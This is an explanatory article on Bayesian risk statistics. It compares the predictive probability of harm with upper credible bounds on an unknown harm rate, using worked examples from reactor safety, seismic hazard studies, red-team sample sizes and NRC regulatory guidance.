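# Predictive probability of harm and upper credible bounds on an unknown harm rate

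## One unknown harm rate and two ways to report it

The predictive probability of harm and the upper credible bound each summarize an uncertain risk as a single number. Both describe the harm rate, θ (theta), which is the probability that a system causes harm on one exposure. An exposure is a single occasion on which harm can occur, such as a demand on a reactor's shutdown system, a mile driven by a driverless car, or one action by an AI agent. For a system that runs continuously, θ is instead a frequency, such as accidents per year. Engineers can't measure θ directly, so they infer its likely value from a record of past exposures and perhaps some knowledge of how the system works.

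In Bayesian statistics, that inference produces a probability distribution over θ. The predictive probability, which is the probability that the next exposure causes harm, is the mean of this distribution. The upper credible bound is a high quantile of it. For example, θ lies below the 95% bound with 95% probability, and that 95% is called the credibility level. A safety limit is often a single figure, such as one failure in ten thousand demands. The predictive probability can be below that figure while the credible bound is above it, and people who work on safety disagree about which of the two the limit should apply to.

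### Chance and ignorance

Even an analyst who knew the harm rate θ exactly could not tell which exposures would end in harm, because that depends on chance. Statisticians call this aleatory (or aleatoric) uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is the analyst's ignorance of θ or of which model of the system is right. More evidence reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty. It may, however, give a better estimate of the distribution that chance follows, as the review *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) notes.

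The usual illustration is a coin. Suppose that coin A is fair and everyone knows it. Coin B comes from a maker of trick coins who sells two models, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time, and the label has come off. Someone with no further information gives each model a probability of one half. The probability that coin B lands heads on the next toss is then

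½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.5,

the same as for coin A. All of the uncertainty about coin A is chance, whereas some of the uncertainty about coin B is ignorance of which model it is.

Suppose each coin is tossed once and lands heads. The probability of heads on coin A's next toss is still 0.5. For coin B, heads was four times as probable under the 80% model as under the 20% model, so the probability of the 80% model rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the probability of heads on the next toss becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Twenty more tosses would almost settle which model is right, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty would come from the randomness of each toss. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) similarly notes that flipping a newly received coin a thousand times would make its owner far more certain of its bias but leave each flip as random as before.

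Long runs of tosses also distinguish the coins. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* takes an example from the philosopher Henry Kyburg, in which a fair coin tossed a million times lands heads between 498,000 and 502,000 times with a probability above 0.999. Such a count is almost impossible for coin B, which will land heads close to 200,000 or 800,000 times. A single toss doesn't show this difference. According to *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020), the aleatory and epistemic parts then combine into uncertainty about one event, which the predictive probability measures. The division between the parts also depends on the model in use. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict it better than chance, so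 uncertainty that had counted as aleatory would become epistemic.

### From the record to the mean

The coin calculation already contains the whole method. The analyst starts from a prior, a probability distribution over θ that expresses what was believed before the evidence came in. Bayes' theorem then reweights each value of θ by how probable it made the record D that the system in fact produced:

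p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) × p(θ).

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over θ after the evidence. The factor p(D | θ) is the likelihood. The symbol ∝ means the right-hand side still has to be divided by a constant so that the probabilities add up to one.

To get from the posterior to a prediction, let H equal 1 if the next exposure causes harm and 0 if it does not. If θ were known, the probability that H = 1 would simply be θ. It is not known, so the analyst averages over all its possible values, each weighted by its posterior probability:

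P(H=1 | D) = ∫ P(H=1 | θ, D) p(θ | D) dθ = ∫ θ p(θ | D) dθ = E[θ | D].

The first step uses the law of total probability. The second assumes that, once θ is known, the past record adds no information about the next exposure. The last integral is the posterior mean of θ, so the predictive probability of harm on the next exposure equals that mean.

The predictive probability of harm from the next exposure is the posterior mean of θ, so it does not reflect the width of the posterior. An analyst who is certain that θ is 0.001 and an analyst who gives weight to much lower and much higher values that average 0.001 will report the same probability. The upper credible bound reflects some of the posterior's spread because it depends on the upper tail. It is the value u that satisfies P(θ ≤ u | D) = 0.95, where 0.95 can be replaced by another credibility level.

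### A thousand exposures without harm

Suppose a system runs through 1,000 independent exposures and causes no harm. The simplest prior is the uniform one, which spreads probability evenly over every value of θ from 0 to 1. Atzinger and Brooks (1972) described this prior as essentially complete ignorance in *Comparison of Bayesian and Classical Analysis for a Class of Decision Problems*, a US Army report on tests that end in success or failure, such as hit-or-miss missile flights. They thought it conservative and somewhat unrealistic for such work. It is conservative about harm because its mean is 0.5, so before the first exposure an analyst using it expects the system to cause harm in half of all exposures.

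If the harm rate is θ, the probability of a clean record over 1,000 exposures is (1 − θ)^1000. This is about 0.00004 for a rate of 0.01, which nearly rules that rate out. It is 0.37 for a rate of 0.001 and 0.90 for 0.0001, so the record does much less to distinguish those two. The same problem arises in red-team tests of AI models, in which testers send a model prompts meant to provoke harmful output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that a clean result on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as probable under a harm rate of 0.001 as under a rate of 0.0005, where a ratio of 1 would mean the result gave no evidence for either rate over the other.

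Multiplying the likelihood by the uniform prior gives a beta posterior. Beta distributions cover the range from 0 to 1 and have two parameters, which here are one plus the number of harms and one plus the number of harmless exposures. The posterior is therefore Beta(1, 1001), with density 1001 × (1 − θ)^1000, which is highest at zero and falls quickly as θ increases.

The mean of a beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of its two parameters, so the predictive probability is 1/1002, or about 0.0010. This is Laplace's rule of succession, under which the probability of harm after k harms in n exposures is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

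For the bounds, the analyst needs the probability that θ exceeds some value u, which for this posterior is (1 − u)^1001. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving gives

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/1001) ≈ 0.0030,

and setting it equal to 0.001 gives the 99.9% bound, about 0.0069. Now let the safety limit be 0.002, or two harms per thousand exposures.

| Number reported | Value after 1,000 clean exposures | Within the limit of 0.002? | Clean exposures needed to meet the limit |
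|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive probability | 0.0010 | Yes | 498 |
| 95% upper credible bound | 0.0030 | No | 1,496 |
| 99.9% upper credible bound | 0.0069 | No | 3,450 |

All three numbers come from one posterior, so an analyst who passes the system and an analyst who fails it can agree on every fact and on the probability that the system exceeds the limit. That probability, P(θ > 0.002), is 0.998^1001, or about 13%, so the system has about an 87% chance of meeting the limit. Atzinger and Brooks regarded this kind of figure, the probability of meeting a stated requirement, as the one decision makers frequently want. The analyst who uses the predictive probability accepts a system with about a 13% chance of being worse than the limit allows, while the analyst who uses the 95% bound rejects a system whose chance of causing harm on the next exposure is half the limit.

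A single harm does not necessarily change either verdict. With one harm in the 1,000 exposures, the posterior becomes Beta(2, 1000), whose mean is 2/1002, just under 0.002. The system still narrowly passes on its predictive probability, while the 95% bound rises to about 0.0047.

The choice of prior still affects the result after a thousand clean exposures. Another common choice is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight on rates close to 0 and close to 1. With the same record, it gives a predictive probability of about 0.0005 and a 95% bound of about 0.0019, which is low enough for the system to pass. A report that gives only the bound leaves out the assumption that decided the outcome.

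The calculation also assumes that exposures are alike and, given θ, independent of one another. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without its test driver stepping in. The paper says its failure rate is then "probably" less than one in a million miles, as long as it stays in the same operating domain. Under a uniform prior, the probability of a rate that low is 63%, and the 95% upper bound is about three failures per million miles. These figures can stop applying if human drivers grow more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, because the million miles would no longer represent current driving conditions.

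Engineers trained in classical statistics would report a confidence bound, which is easy to mistake for a credible bound. Given this one record, θ has a 95% probability of being at or below a 95% upper credible bound. A 95% upper confidence bound comes from a procedure that would put the bound at or above the true θ in at least 95% of repeated records. Atzinger and Brooks complained in 1972 that people often misread confidence coefficients as probabilities about the unknown quantity.

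In the zero-harm case the misreading barely changes the number, because the classical bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), also rounds to 0.0030. To choose a sample size, red-team testers solve the same formula for the number of prompts. Kaur finds that at a harm rate of 0.01, it takes 299 clean prompts to keep the risk of false certification below 5%, and by the same arithmetic a rate of 0.001 takes 2,995. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a verifier that bounds the probability that an agent violates a policy. The paper suggests a Clopper–Pearson limit, the standard exact confidence bound for pass-or-fail data, for the failure rate of a redaction tool, assuming that attackers cannot influence when the tool fails.

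### Where guaranteed safe AI meets the choice

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier computes how well the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model may be a probability distribution over theories, each of which assigns its own probability of harm to a given action. This gives a distribution over θ for that action, and the verifier can report its mean or a high quantile. The definition allows either, since it accepts a probabilistic bound, an asymptotic guarantee or "other comparable assurance". A guardrail that blocks any action above a fixed threshold of estimated harm has to use either the mean or a quantile, even if it relies on an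 ideal predictor of the kind that *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) tries to build, which approximates the Bayesian posterior. A posterior over a handful of rival theories need not have the smooth shape of Beta(1, 1001), and its upper bound can be far more than three times its mean.

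## How far apart the two numbers can be

With a uniform prior and 1,000 clean exposures, the 95% upper credible bound is about three times the predictive probability. For any posterior, the bound is at most 20 times the predictive probability, but the predictive probability can exceed the bound by any factor.

### The ceiling on the bound

Let u be the upper credible bound at level 1 − δ, which is the smallest value for which P(θ ≤ u) is at least 1 − δ. For a 95% bound, δ is 0.05, and for a 99.9% bound, it is 0.001. If the posterior puts all its probability on a few separate values, P(θ ≤ u) may be greater than 1 − δ. In every case, θ is at or above u with probability at least δ.

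Now replace every rate at or above u with u itself, and every rate below u with zero. Neither change can raise the average, so

E[θ] ≥ u × P(θ ≥ u) ≥ u × δ.

Dividing by δ gives u ≤ E[θ]/δ. This is a case of Markov's inequality, which holds for any quantity that can't be negative. A 95% bound is therefore at most 20 times the predictive probability, and a 99.9% bound at most 1,000 times. If the predictive probability is 0.0001, the 95% bound is no higher than 0.002, whatever the shape of the posterior. For the inequality to guarantee that the 99.9% bound is no higher than 0.002, the predictive probability must be 0.000002 or less.

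Few posteriors come near the ceiling. One example that does puts 5.1% probability on a harm rate of 0.02 and the rest on a rate of zero. Its mean is 0.00102 and its 95% upper bound is 0.02, nearly 20 times higher. If the probability on 0.02 falls from 5.1% to 4.9%, the mean falls only slightly, to 0.00098, but the 95% bound drops to zero.

### No limit in the other direction

That drop to zero shows why the mean can be any number of times larger than the bound. Rates above the 95% bound have a combined probability of up to 5%, and raising those rates increases the mean but leaves the bound unchanged.

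When θ is a probability, it can't exceed 1, and this does limit the difference between the two numbers. Counting every rate up to u as u and every higher rate as 1 gives

E[θ] ≤ (1 − δ) × u + δ.

A system whose 95% bound exactly meets a limit of 0.002 could have a predictive probability of harm as high as 0.052, which is 26 times the limit. If 0.002 is instead the 99.9% bound, the predictive probability is at most 0.003. These maximums don't apply when θ is a frequency, because a frequency can be arbitrarily large.

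Suppose an analyst has two hypotheses about a system. Under the benign one, which has 99% probability, θ is one in a billion. Under the dangerous one, which has 1% probability, θ is 0.1. The predictive probability is

0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001,

and almost all of it comes from the dangerous hypothesis. The 95% bound is one in a billion, a million times lower than the mean, because the benign hypothesis alone accounts for more than 95% of the probability. The 99.9% bound is 0.1, a hundred times higher than the mean. The table gives the same three numbers for other weights on the dangerous hypothesis.

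| Probability of the dangerous hypothesis | Predictive probability | 95% bound | 99.9% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.00005 | One in a billion | One in a billion |
| 1% | 0.001 | One in a billion | 0.1 |
| 6% | 0.006 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The predictive probability rises in proportion to the weight on the dangerous hypothesis. Each bound has only two possible values and jumps between them when that weight crosses δ, so most changes in the evidence leave it unchanged, but a small one can change it greatly. Starting from the 1% case, the 99.9% bound is still 0.1 after 21 clean exposures. The 22nd lowers it to one in a billion, while the predictive probability falls only from about 0.00011 to 0.00010.

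### The prior and the credibility level

A smooth posterior doesn't jump like this, but its bound still depends on the credibility level. In the example with 1,000 clean exposures and a uniform prior, the bound is close to ln(1/δ)/1001. Each tenfold reduction in δ adds about 0.0023 to the bound and leaves the predictive probability unchanged. Even the 99.9% bound is only about seven times the mean, far below the ceiling of 1,000 times the mean, because the probability of high rates falls off quickly.

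The prior moves both numbers. An analyst who thinks that very low rates are plausible might use a log-uniform prior, which gives equal probability to every tenfold range, here from one in a billion up to 1. Another analyst might think there is an even chance that the design rules out the harm completely, and so put half the prior probability on θ = 0 and spread the other half uniformly. The same 1,000 clean exposures then give these results:

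| Prior | Predictive probability | 95% bound | 99.9% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 | 0.0069 |
| Log-uniform from one in a billion to 1 | 0.000075 | 0.00043 | 0.0030 |
| Half on exactly zero, half uniform | 0.000001 | 0 | 0 |

The log-uniform prior lowers the predictive probability by a factor of 13 and the 95% bound by a factor of 7, so the ratio between them grows. Against a limit of 0.002, the system now passes on its 95% bound and fails only on its 99.9% bound. Raising the lower end of the prior from one in a billion to one in a million roughly doubles both the predictive probability and the 95% bound, although 1,000 exposures can't distinguish between rates that low.

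If half the prior probability is on a harm rate of zero, the probability that the system can cause the harm at all is 1/1002 after the clean record. That is just under 0.001, so even the 99.9% upper bound is zero. The predictive probability of harm is about one in a million, so its ratio to the bound is infinite.

### Lognormal failure rates

Risk analysts often describe an uncertain failure rate with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, in *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a guide for aerospace engineers, recommend it because a failure rate is always positive and its distribution has a long tail on the right. The median is exp(μ), the mean is exp(μ + σ²/2), and the 95th percentile is exp(μ + 1.645σ). Dividing the 95th percentile by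 the mean gives

95% bound / mean = exp(1.645σ − σ²/2).

The exponent is largest when σ = 1.645, so a lognormal 95% bound is at most exp(1.353) ≈ 3.9 times the mean, well below Markov's ceiling of 20. The exponent returns to zero at σ = 3.29, and for any larger σ the mean is higher than the 95% bound.

Engineers usually state the width of a lognormal distribution as an error factor, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, which equals exp(1.645σ). The mean exceeds the 95th percentile when the error factor is above about 224. The table shows three distributions with a median of one accident per million years, and all its rates are per million years.

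| Error factor | σ | Mean | 95% bound | 99.9% bound | Percentile at which the mean lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.7 | 10 | 76 | 76th |
| 100 | 2.80 | 50 | 100 | 5,700 | 92nd |
| 1,000 | 4.20 | 6,800 | 1,000 | 430,000 | 98th |

At an error factor of 1,000, the mean is nearly seven times the 95% bound and about 1/64 of the 99.9% bound. Rates above the 95th percentile contribute 99.5% of the mean, compared with 40% at an error factor of 10. The mean of such a wide distribution therefore mostly reflects what the analyst assumed about its top 5%.

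The effect of greater uncertainty depends on whether the analyst holds the median or the mean fixed. Britton and colleagues take a reported rate of 50 failures per million hours and widen the error factor from 3 to 9. If the 50 is the median, the mean rises from 62 to 122 and the 95th percentile from 150 to 450. If the 50 is the mean, the median falls from 40 to 20 and the 95th percentile rises only from 120 to 184. In a hypothetical choice between two spacecraft designs, the preferred design depended on whether the analyst treated reported rates as medians or means.

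In an extension of their example, with the mean fixed at 50, the 95% bound peaks at about 193, when the error factor is 15, then falls to 99 at an error factor of 100 and 7.4 at 1,000. An analyst who is much less certain about the system but keeps the same mean can therefore report a lower upper bound. Britton and colleagues advise fixing the median instead, because adding uncertainty around a fixed mean shifts most of the distribution towards lower rates, which they consider non-conservative.

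They also warn that experts asked for a 5th and a 95th percentile tend to give values closer to the 25th and 75th. For a lognormal, this error can put the mean above the 95% bound. If an expert states an error factor of 10 but the stated 95th percentile is really the 75th, σ is 3.4 and the true error factor is about 275. The 95% bound is then about 275 times the median, and the mean is about 339 times the median.

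### Spreads measured in practice

Whether real posteriors are wide enough for this to happen is an empirical question. *Perspectives and Uses*, from a risk study by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives distributions for the frequency of core damage at five American nuclear plants, excluding external events such as earthquakes. The 95th percentile is between ten and a hundred times the 5th. If the distributions were lognormal, the error factors would be about 3 to 10, and the 95% bound would be roughly 2.5 to 3.8 times the mean. At the Grand Gulf plant, the median is about one in a million per year and the 95th percentile is above one in a hundred thousand. The true spread may be wider, since NRC cautions that the study left out some types of accident, which makes very low estimates hard to interpret.

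More data come from probabilistic seismic hazard assessments, which estimate how often, per year, the shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. A hazard curve plots that frequency against the strength of the shaking. Analysts make rival models of earthquake sources and ground motion the branches of a logic tree, and experts weight each branch. Mäntyniemi, Malm and colleagues (2023), in *Valorization of probabilistic seismic hazard results in Finland*, show a tree with 6,885 branches for a single site. Each route through the tree produces a hazard curve. At a given strength of shaking, the weighted curves form a distribution over the annual frequency, like a posterior over θ. Seismologists report its mean and several quantiles, which they call fractiles, and they disagree about which of the resulting curves a designer should use.

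Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026), in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, compared thirty site-specific assessments, twenty-nine for nuclear facilities and one for an offshore oil platform. The sites were in Europe, North America, Brazil, South Africa and Japan. The comparison covered three measures of shaking at annual frequencies from 1 in 475 to 1 in 100,000, and included only studies that had published a mean and at least two fractiles.

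In most of the studies, the mean ground motion was about 1.2 times the median, and nearly all the ratios were between 1.0 and 1.5. The 84th-percentile ground motion was typically two to three times the 16th-percentile value. The spread, measured as the standard deviation of a fitted lognormal, was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas found the mean-to-median ratio a poor measure of spread because it depends heavily on a few extreme branches. At the Hanford site in the United States, for instance, the ratio rose for rarer earthquakes while the spread between fractiles stayed about the same.

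These figures compare strengths of shaking at a fixed frequency, but a harm rate is a frequency. The slope of the hazard curve converts one into the other. On logarithmic scales the slopes in these studies were between 1.5 and 3.5, so a ratio of 1.2 in ground motion becomes a ratio of about 1.3 to 1.9 in frequency (1.2^1.5 to 1.2^3.5). Multiplying the standard deviations by the slopes gives a σ for the frequency of between 0.45 and 2.1. If the curves are roughly parallel and the distributions lognormal, the 95% bound on the frequency is between 1.9 and 3.9 times its mean.

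Some studies fall well outside that range. A hazard study of the Vogtle nuclear plant by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had a standard deviation of about 1.2 for two of the three measures of shaking, roughly double the average. With a hazard-curve slope above about 2.7, the mean frequency would then be above the 95% bound. An assessment for the Koeberg plant in South Africa had a similar spread for the more frequent earthquakes, but a more formal study two years later had an ordinary spread. A study of the Krško plant in Slovenia had a standard deviation of only about 0.1 for peak ground acceleration.

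The Vogtle figures come from a 1994 revision that had already narrowed Livermore's estimates. Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* explains how. In the 1980s, Livermore asked experts for the intercept and slope of a line relating the number of earthquakes to their magnitude, with an uncertainty for each. Combining the two uncertainties could produce unrealistically high rates of large earthquakes. In 1992, interviewers asked directly for a median and a range for the number of earthquakes at two magnitudes. The experts' preferred values hardly changed, but their ranges narrowed considerably. That change alone cut the mean frequency of shaking above 0.2 g, a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity, by about a factor of five. With new ground-motion estimates as well, the mean fell by a factor of 5 to 30. At the plants for which Sobel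 plotted the fractiles, the median fell too, so the narrower tail doesn't explain the whole reduction.

The mean can also fall at different percentiles within a single study. In Mäntyniemi and colleagues' example for a Finnish reactor site, the mean curve is closer to the median at an annual frequency of one in 100,000 but closer to the 84th percentile at one in ten million, and it continues to approach that percentile at lower frequencies. In a lognormal distribution, a mean at the 84th percentile corresponds to σ = 2, which makes the mean 7.4 times the median and the 95% bound 3.6 times the mean.

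The uncertainty a study reports depends partly on how thoroughly its analysts looked for it. In *Comparison of the Ranges of Uncertainty Captured in Different Seismic-Hazard Studies*, Douglas, Ulrich and colleagues (2014) compared regional, national and site-specific assessments at annual frequencies of 1 in 475 and 1 in 2,475. American guidelines grade such studies from level 1, done by a small team using published data, to level 4, done by many experts following a formal procedure. At four Swiss reactor sites, a level 4 study gave a wider spread than a Europe-wide assessment that Douglas and colleagues placed at level 2. The gap between mean and median was large in the level 3 and 4 studies and generally small in the European one. The more elaborate studies often included more extreme alternatives in their logic trees, and the most severe alternatives strongly affect the mean.

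The later comparison of thirty studies found that the level made little difference overall, perhaps because regulators also hold other nuclear studies to strict requirements. One clear exception was Yucca Mountain, the proposed American nuclear waste site, where the standard deviation for shaking with a period of one second was about 0.2 in a preliminary study and about 0.5 in the more thorough level 4 study that followed. Both comparisons found that uncertainty was generally higher in stable regions than in seismically active ones, where there are more earthquakes to learn from.

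## The case for a single predictive probability

Decision analysts use the predictive probability to decide about the next exposure and ignore the upper credible bound, however far apart the two numbers are. This view goes back to statisticians such as Bruno de Finetti, who held that a probability expresses a person's knowledge about an event and that the person could state it as a fair price for a bet. Dennis Lindley, who worked in the same tradition, paired probabilities with utilities, numbers that express preferences between consequences. An appendix on risk analysis from the National Academies, an American scientific advisory body, draws on both men and treats risk as the probability of each consequence times its utility, summed over all consequences.

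Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, applied this view to the failure of nuclear power plants. He described uncertainty about a probability as uncertainty about a "definitive number", which a person would adopt as the probability of the event if they knew it. The harm rate θ is such a number. Howard argued that logical consistency requires the probability of a single occurrence to be the mean of the distribution over the definitive number. He rejected the median, which others had suggested, and held that any decision made without further information must also use the mean.

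### Expected loss on one exposure

Suppose an operator has to decide whether to run a system for one exposure. Running it brings a benefit B, and if it causes harm, the operator also suffers a loss L. Refusing brings neither. If θ were known, the expected net gain from running the system would be B − Lθ. Since θ is unknown, the operator averages this gain over the posterior:

∫ (B − Lθ) p(θ | D) dθ = B − L ∫ θ p(θ | D) dθ = B − L × E[θ | D].

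B and L are constants and come outside the integral, so the result depends on the posterior only through its mean, E[θ | D]. The operator should run the system when this mean is below B/L.

If each exposure brings a benefit of 1 and each harm a loss of 500, the break-even harm rate is 1/500, or 0.002, the same as the safety limit in the earlier example. After 1,000 clean exposures and with a uniform prior, the predictive probability of harm is 1/1002, so the expected loss per exposure is about 0.5 and the expected net gain is also about 0.5. An operator who uses the 95% upper bound of 0.0030 instead calculates a loss of about 1.5, which exceeds the benefit, and so refuses and gives up that expected gain on every exposure.

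The mean of θ already accounts for the 13% probability that θ is above 0.002, where running the system loses more than it gains. When θ is above 0.002, it averages about 0.0030, and each exposure loses about 0.50 on balance. When θ is below 0.002, it averages about 0.0007, and each exposure gains about 0.66. Weighting these results by their probabilities gives a gain of 0.57 and a loss of 0.07, for a net gain of 0.50 per exposure.

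The expected gain lost by refusing is easier to see across many systems. An operator might have 10,000 unrelated systems, each with its own unknown harm rate and a record of 1,000 clean exposures. If each runs once more and the posterior is right, about ten will cause harm, for a total loss of 5,000 against a benefit of 10,000. An operator who relies on the mean runs them all and can expect to finish about 5,000 ahead, while one who relies on the 95% bound runs none. Running them all would lose overall only if more than 20 systems caused harm, which has a probability below 0.2%.

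Refusing would be right if harm were about three times as bad, since 1,500 × 0.0010 equals 500 × 0.0030. On the decision-analytic view, an operator who thinks harm is that serious should raise L. Using the bound also changes the effective weight on harm, but how much depends on the shape of the posterior, and the change is sometimes in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, θ is 0.1 under a dangerous hypothesis and one in a billion under a benign one. If the dangerous hypothesis has a probability of 4%, the predictive probability is 0.004 and the expected loss is 2, twice the benefit. But the 95% bound is one in a billion, so an operator who relies on it runs the system.

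Keller, Parent and Pasanisi object, in *Should industrial uncertainty analysis be Bayesian?*, that an analyst who reports a predictive probability has implicitly chosen a squared-error penalty, even where underestimating is much worse than overestimating. If the penalty is proportional to the square of the error, the best estimate of an unknown quantity is the posterior mean. If the penalty is proportional to the error itself, and underestimates are penalized 19 times as heavily as overestimates of the same size, the best estimate is the 95th percentile of the posterior.

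Their objection applies when the loss comes from a wrong estimate. In the example, the operator's loss comes from harm, and the derivation requires no assumption about the loss from misjudging θ. A quantile can still be the right answer when the decision is to choose a quantity, such as the height of a dam. The relevant quantile then comes from the predictive distribution of next year's highest water level, which averages over uncertainty about the river's behavior, rather than from the distribution of an unknown flood rate.

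### A coin that has already landed

The expected-loss calculation treats ignorance and chance alike. A common argument for this uses a hidden coin, and appears in the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, part of an expert panel's review of methods for assessing earthquake hazard. Before someone tosses a fair coin, all the uncertainty about the result is aleatory. Once the coin has landed and is hidden under the person's hand, the result is fixed and all the uncertainty is epistemic. A rational bettor would pay the same for a bet on heads at both times, because nothing the bettor knows about the result has changed.

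In this example, the probability of heads is known to be 0.5 before the toss, so the mean and the 95% upper bound are both 0.5. After the toss, heads is either certain or impossible, with equal probability. The mean is still 0.5, but the upper bound has risen to 1.

For a rare harm, the bound can fall instead. Suppose a maintenance crew leaves a safety valve shut after one job in a thousand, at random. Before a job, the mean and the 95% bound on the probability of a shut valve are both 0.001. After the job but before any inspection, the valve is either shut or open, so that probability is either one or zero. The mean is still 0.001, but the 95% bound drops to zero because there is a 99.9% probability that the valve is open. The plant is no safer than the mean indicated before the job.

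De Finetti's betting argument leads to the same conclusion. The trick coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal probability, so the 95% upper bound on its chance of heads is 0.8. A bettor who uses this bound as a price will pay 0.8 for a ticket worth 1 if the next toss lands heads. The same bettor gives "heads, and this is the 20% coin" a probability of 0.1 and "heads, and this is the 80% coin" a probability of 0.4, and will sell tickets on those events at those prices. A bookmaker can therefore sell the bettor the first ticket for 0.8 and buy the other two for a total of 0.5. If the coin lands heads, the bookmaker owes 1 and is owed 1, and if it lands tails, nobody owes anything. The bookmaker keeps 0.3 either way. Given the other two prices, 0.5 is the only price for the first ticket that rules out a certain loss for the bettor.

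The betting argument shows that an upper bound can't replace the probability of harm in an expected-loss calculation. It doesn't show that an engineer who compares the bound with a safety limit is irrational, because the engineer isn't offering to bet at odds set by the bound.

The hidden coin also differs from the untossed one because someone could lift the hand and look, and this difference can matter. Howard finds that knowing whether the event will occur is worth at least as much as knowing the definitive number. In the operator's example, knowing θ exactly would be worth about 0.07 per exposure, because the operator could then refuse whenever θ was above 0.002. Knowing whether the next exposure would cause harm would be worth about 0.50.

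### How the US nuclear regulator uses means

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares mean risk estimates with limits. Its *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (revision 3, 2018) is a guide for reactor operators who want to change the design or operating terms their license is based on. The guide's main measure is the core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor-year. The NRC's response to a proposed change depends on how much it would increase that frequency.

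| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | NRC's response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers the change, usually without a calculation of the plant's total frequency |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers the change only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider the change |

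A second set of limits, each ten times lower, covers large early releases of radioactive material. For both sets, NRC states that mean values are "the appropriate numerical measures to use in the initial comparison" because of how the limits were developed. It does not give an expected-loss argument like Howard's. The practice predates the current guide. In a staff paper on an earlier draft, NRC (1997) intended operators to compare mean estimates with the limit of 1 in 10,000.

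NRC could have compared the 95th percentile with its limit instead of the mean. Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, quote nuclear guidance that this is just as straightforward, but that most regulatory applications specify the mean. With the spread found in NRC's earlier risk study, a plant with a mean of 1 in 20,000 would meet the limit of 1 in 10,000 on its mean but exceed it on its 95% bound.

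The mean should be calculated for the final result, after the uncertain inputs have been combined. Suppose an accident requires two identical pumps to fail, and both have the same unknown failure probability θ, with the posterior from 1,000 clean exposures. Squaring the mean of θ gives an accident probability of about one in a million. The correct figure is the mean of θ², about two in a million, because if one pump is worse than expected, so is the other. The NRC calls this the state-of-knowledge correlation. It expects operators to carry the uncertainty in the inputs through the whole calculation unless they can show that the correlation doesn't matter to the decision.

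NRC accepts that mean values deal adequately with uncertainty about parameters such as equipment failure rates, but not with uncertainty about which model is right or what the analysis omits. Operators must therefore identify the reasonable alternative assumptions that would push the result towards the limit, though NRC doesn't expect an exhaustive search. For each one, they must either recalculate the risk or explain why the assumption does not apply to their plant. An alternative counts as reasonable if it has broad acceptance among specialists and at least as sound a technical basis as the assumption it would replace.

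Some risks, such as the effect of an organization's performance on safety, have no agreed method of analysis. When a study leaves something out, operators can extend the analysis, apply a stricter limit, or argue that the omission has little effect on the decision. They can also redesign the proposed change so that it doesn't affect the uncertain part of the plant.

The closer a calculated result is to a limit, the more detail NRC asks for and the more intensively it reviews the proposal. It treats the limits as approximate and requires safety margins and several independent layers of protection, whatever the calculated frequency. NRC explains that it allows only small increases in risk partly because of uncertainty, so some of its caution is in where it sets the limits. Setting limits this way is close to the decision analysts' advice to express caution through L, but NRC's other requirements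 go well beyond comparing one mean with one limit.

NRC is now revising its wider framework. Its list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, includes an August 2026 draft on comprehensive risk metrics. That month, NRC also invited comments on its *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2026), which covers how its staff should review risk assessments and supplements the existing guidance.

### When the derivation holds

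The expected-loss derivation assumes a single exposure, a loss linear in θ, no chance to learn more and revise the decision later, and a posterior that the decision maker accepts. It can fail when any of these assumptions is false.

If the operator commits to n exposures and the losses add up, the expected total loss is n × L × E[θ], where L is the loss from one harm and θ is the unknown harm rate. This still depends only on the mean of θ. If a single harm ends the program, or ten harms are more than ten times as bad as one, the expected loss depends on more than the mean. Howard shows that the probability of a given number of occurrences in n trials depends on the first n moments of the distribution, which are the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θⁿ. Strigini and Wright find that treating the mean as the true rate underestimates the chance of getting through all the exposures without a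 harm.

With one exposure and a fixed L, the loss is always linear in θ. This holds even if the operator is averse to very large losses, because L can be made larger to account for that. Linearity fails if the operator pays for the rate itself. Suppose a regulator will establish the true rate and charge the operator a penalty if it is above 0.002. The expected penalty then depends on the 13% probability that the rate exceeds the limit, which can't be calculated from the mean alone. In the running example, refusing would be the better choice if the penalty were more than about 3.7 per exposure.

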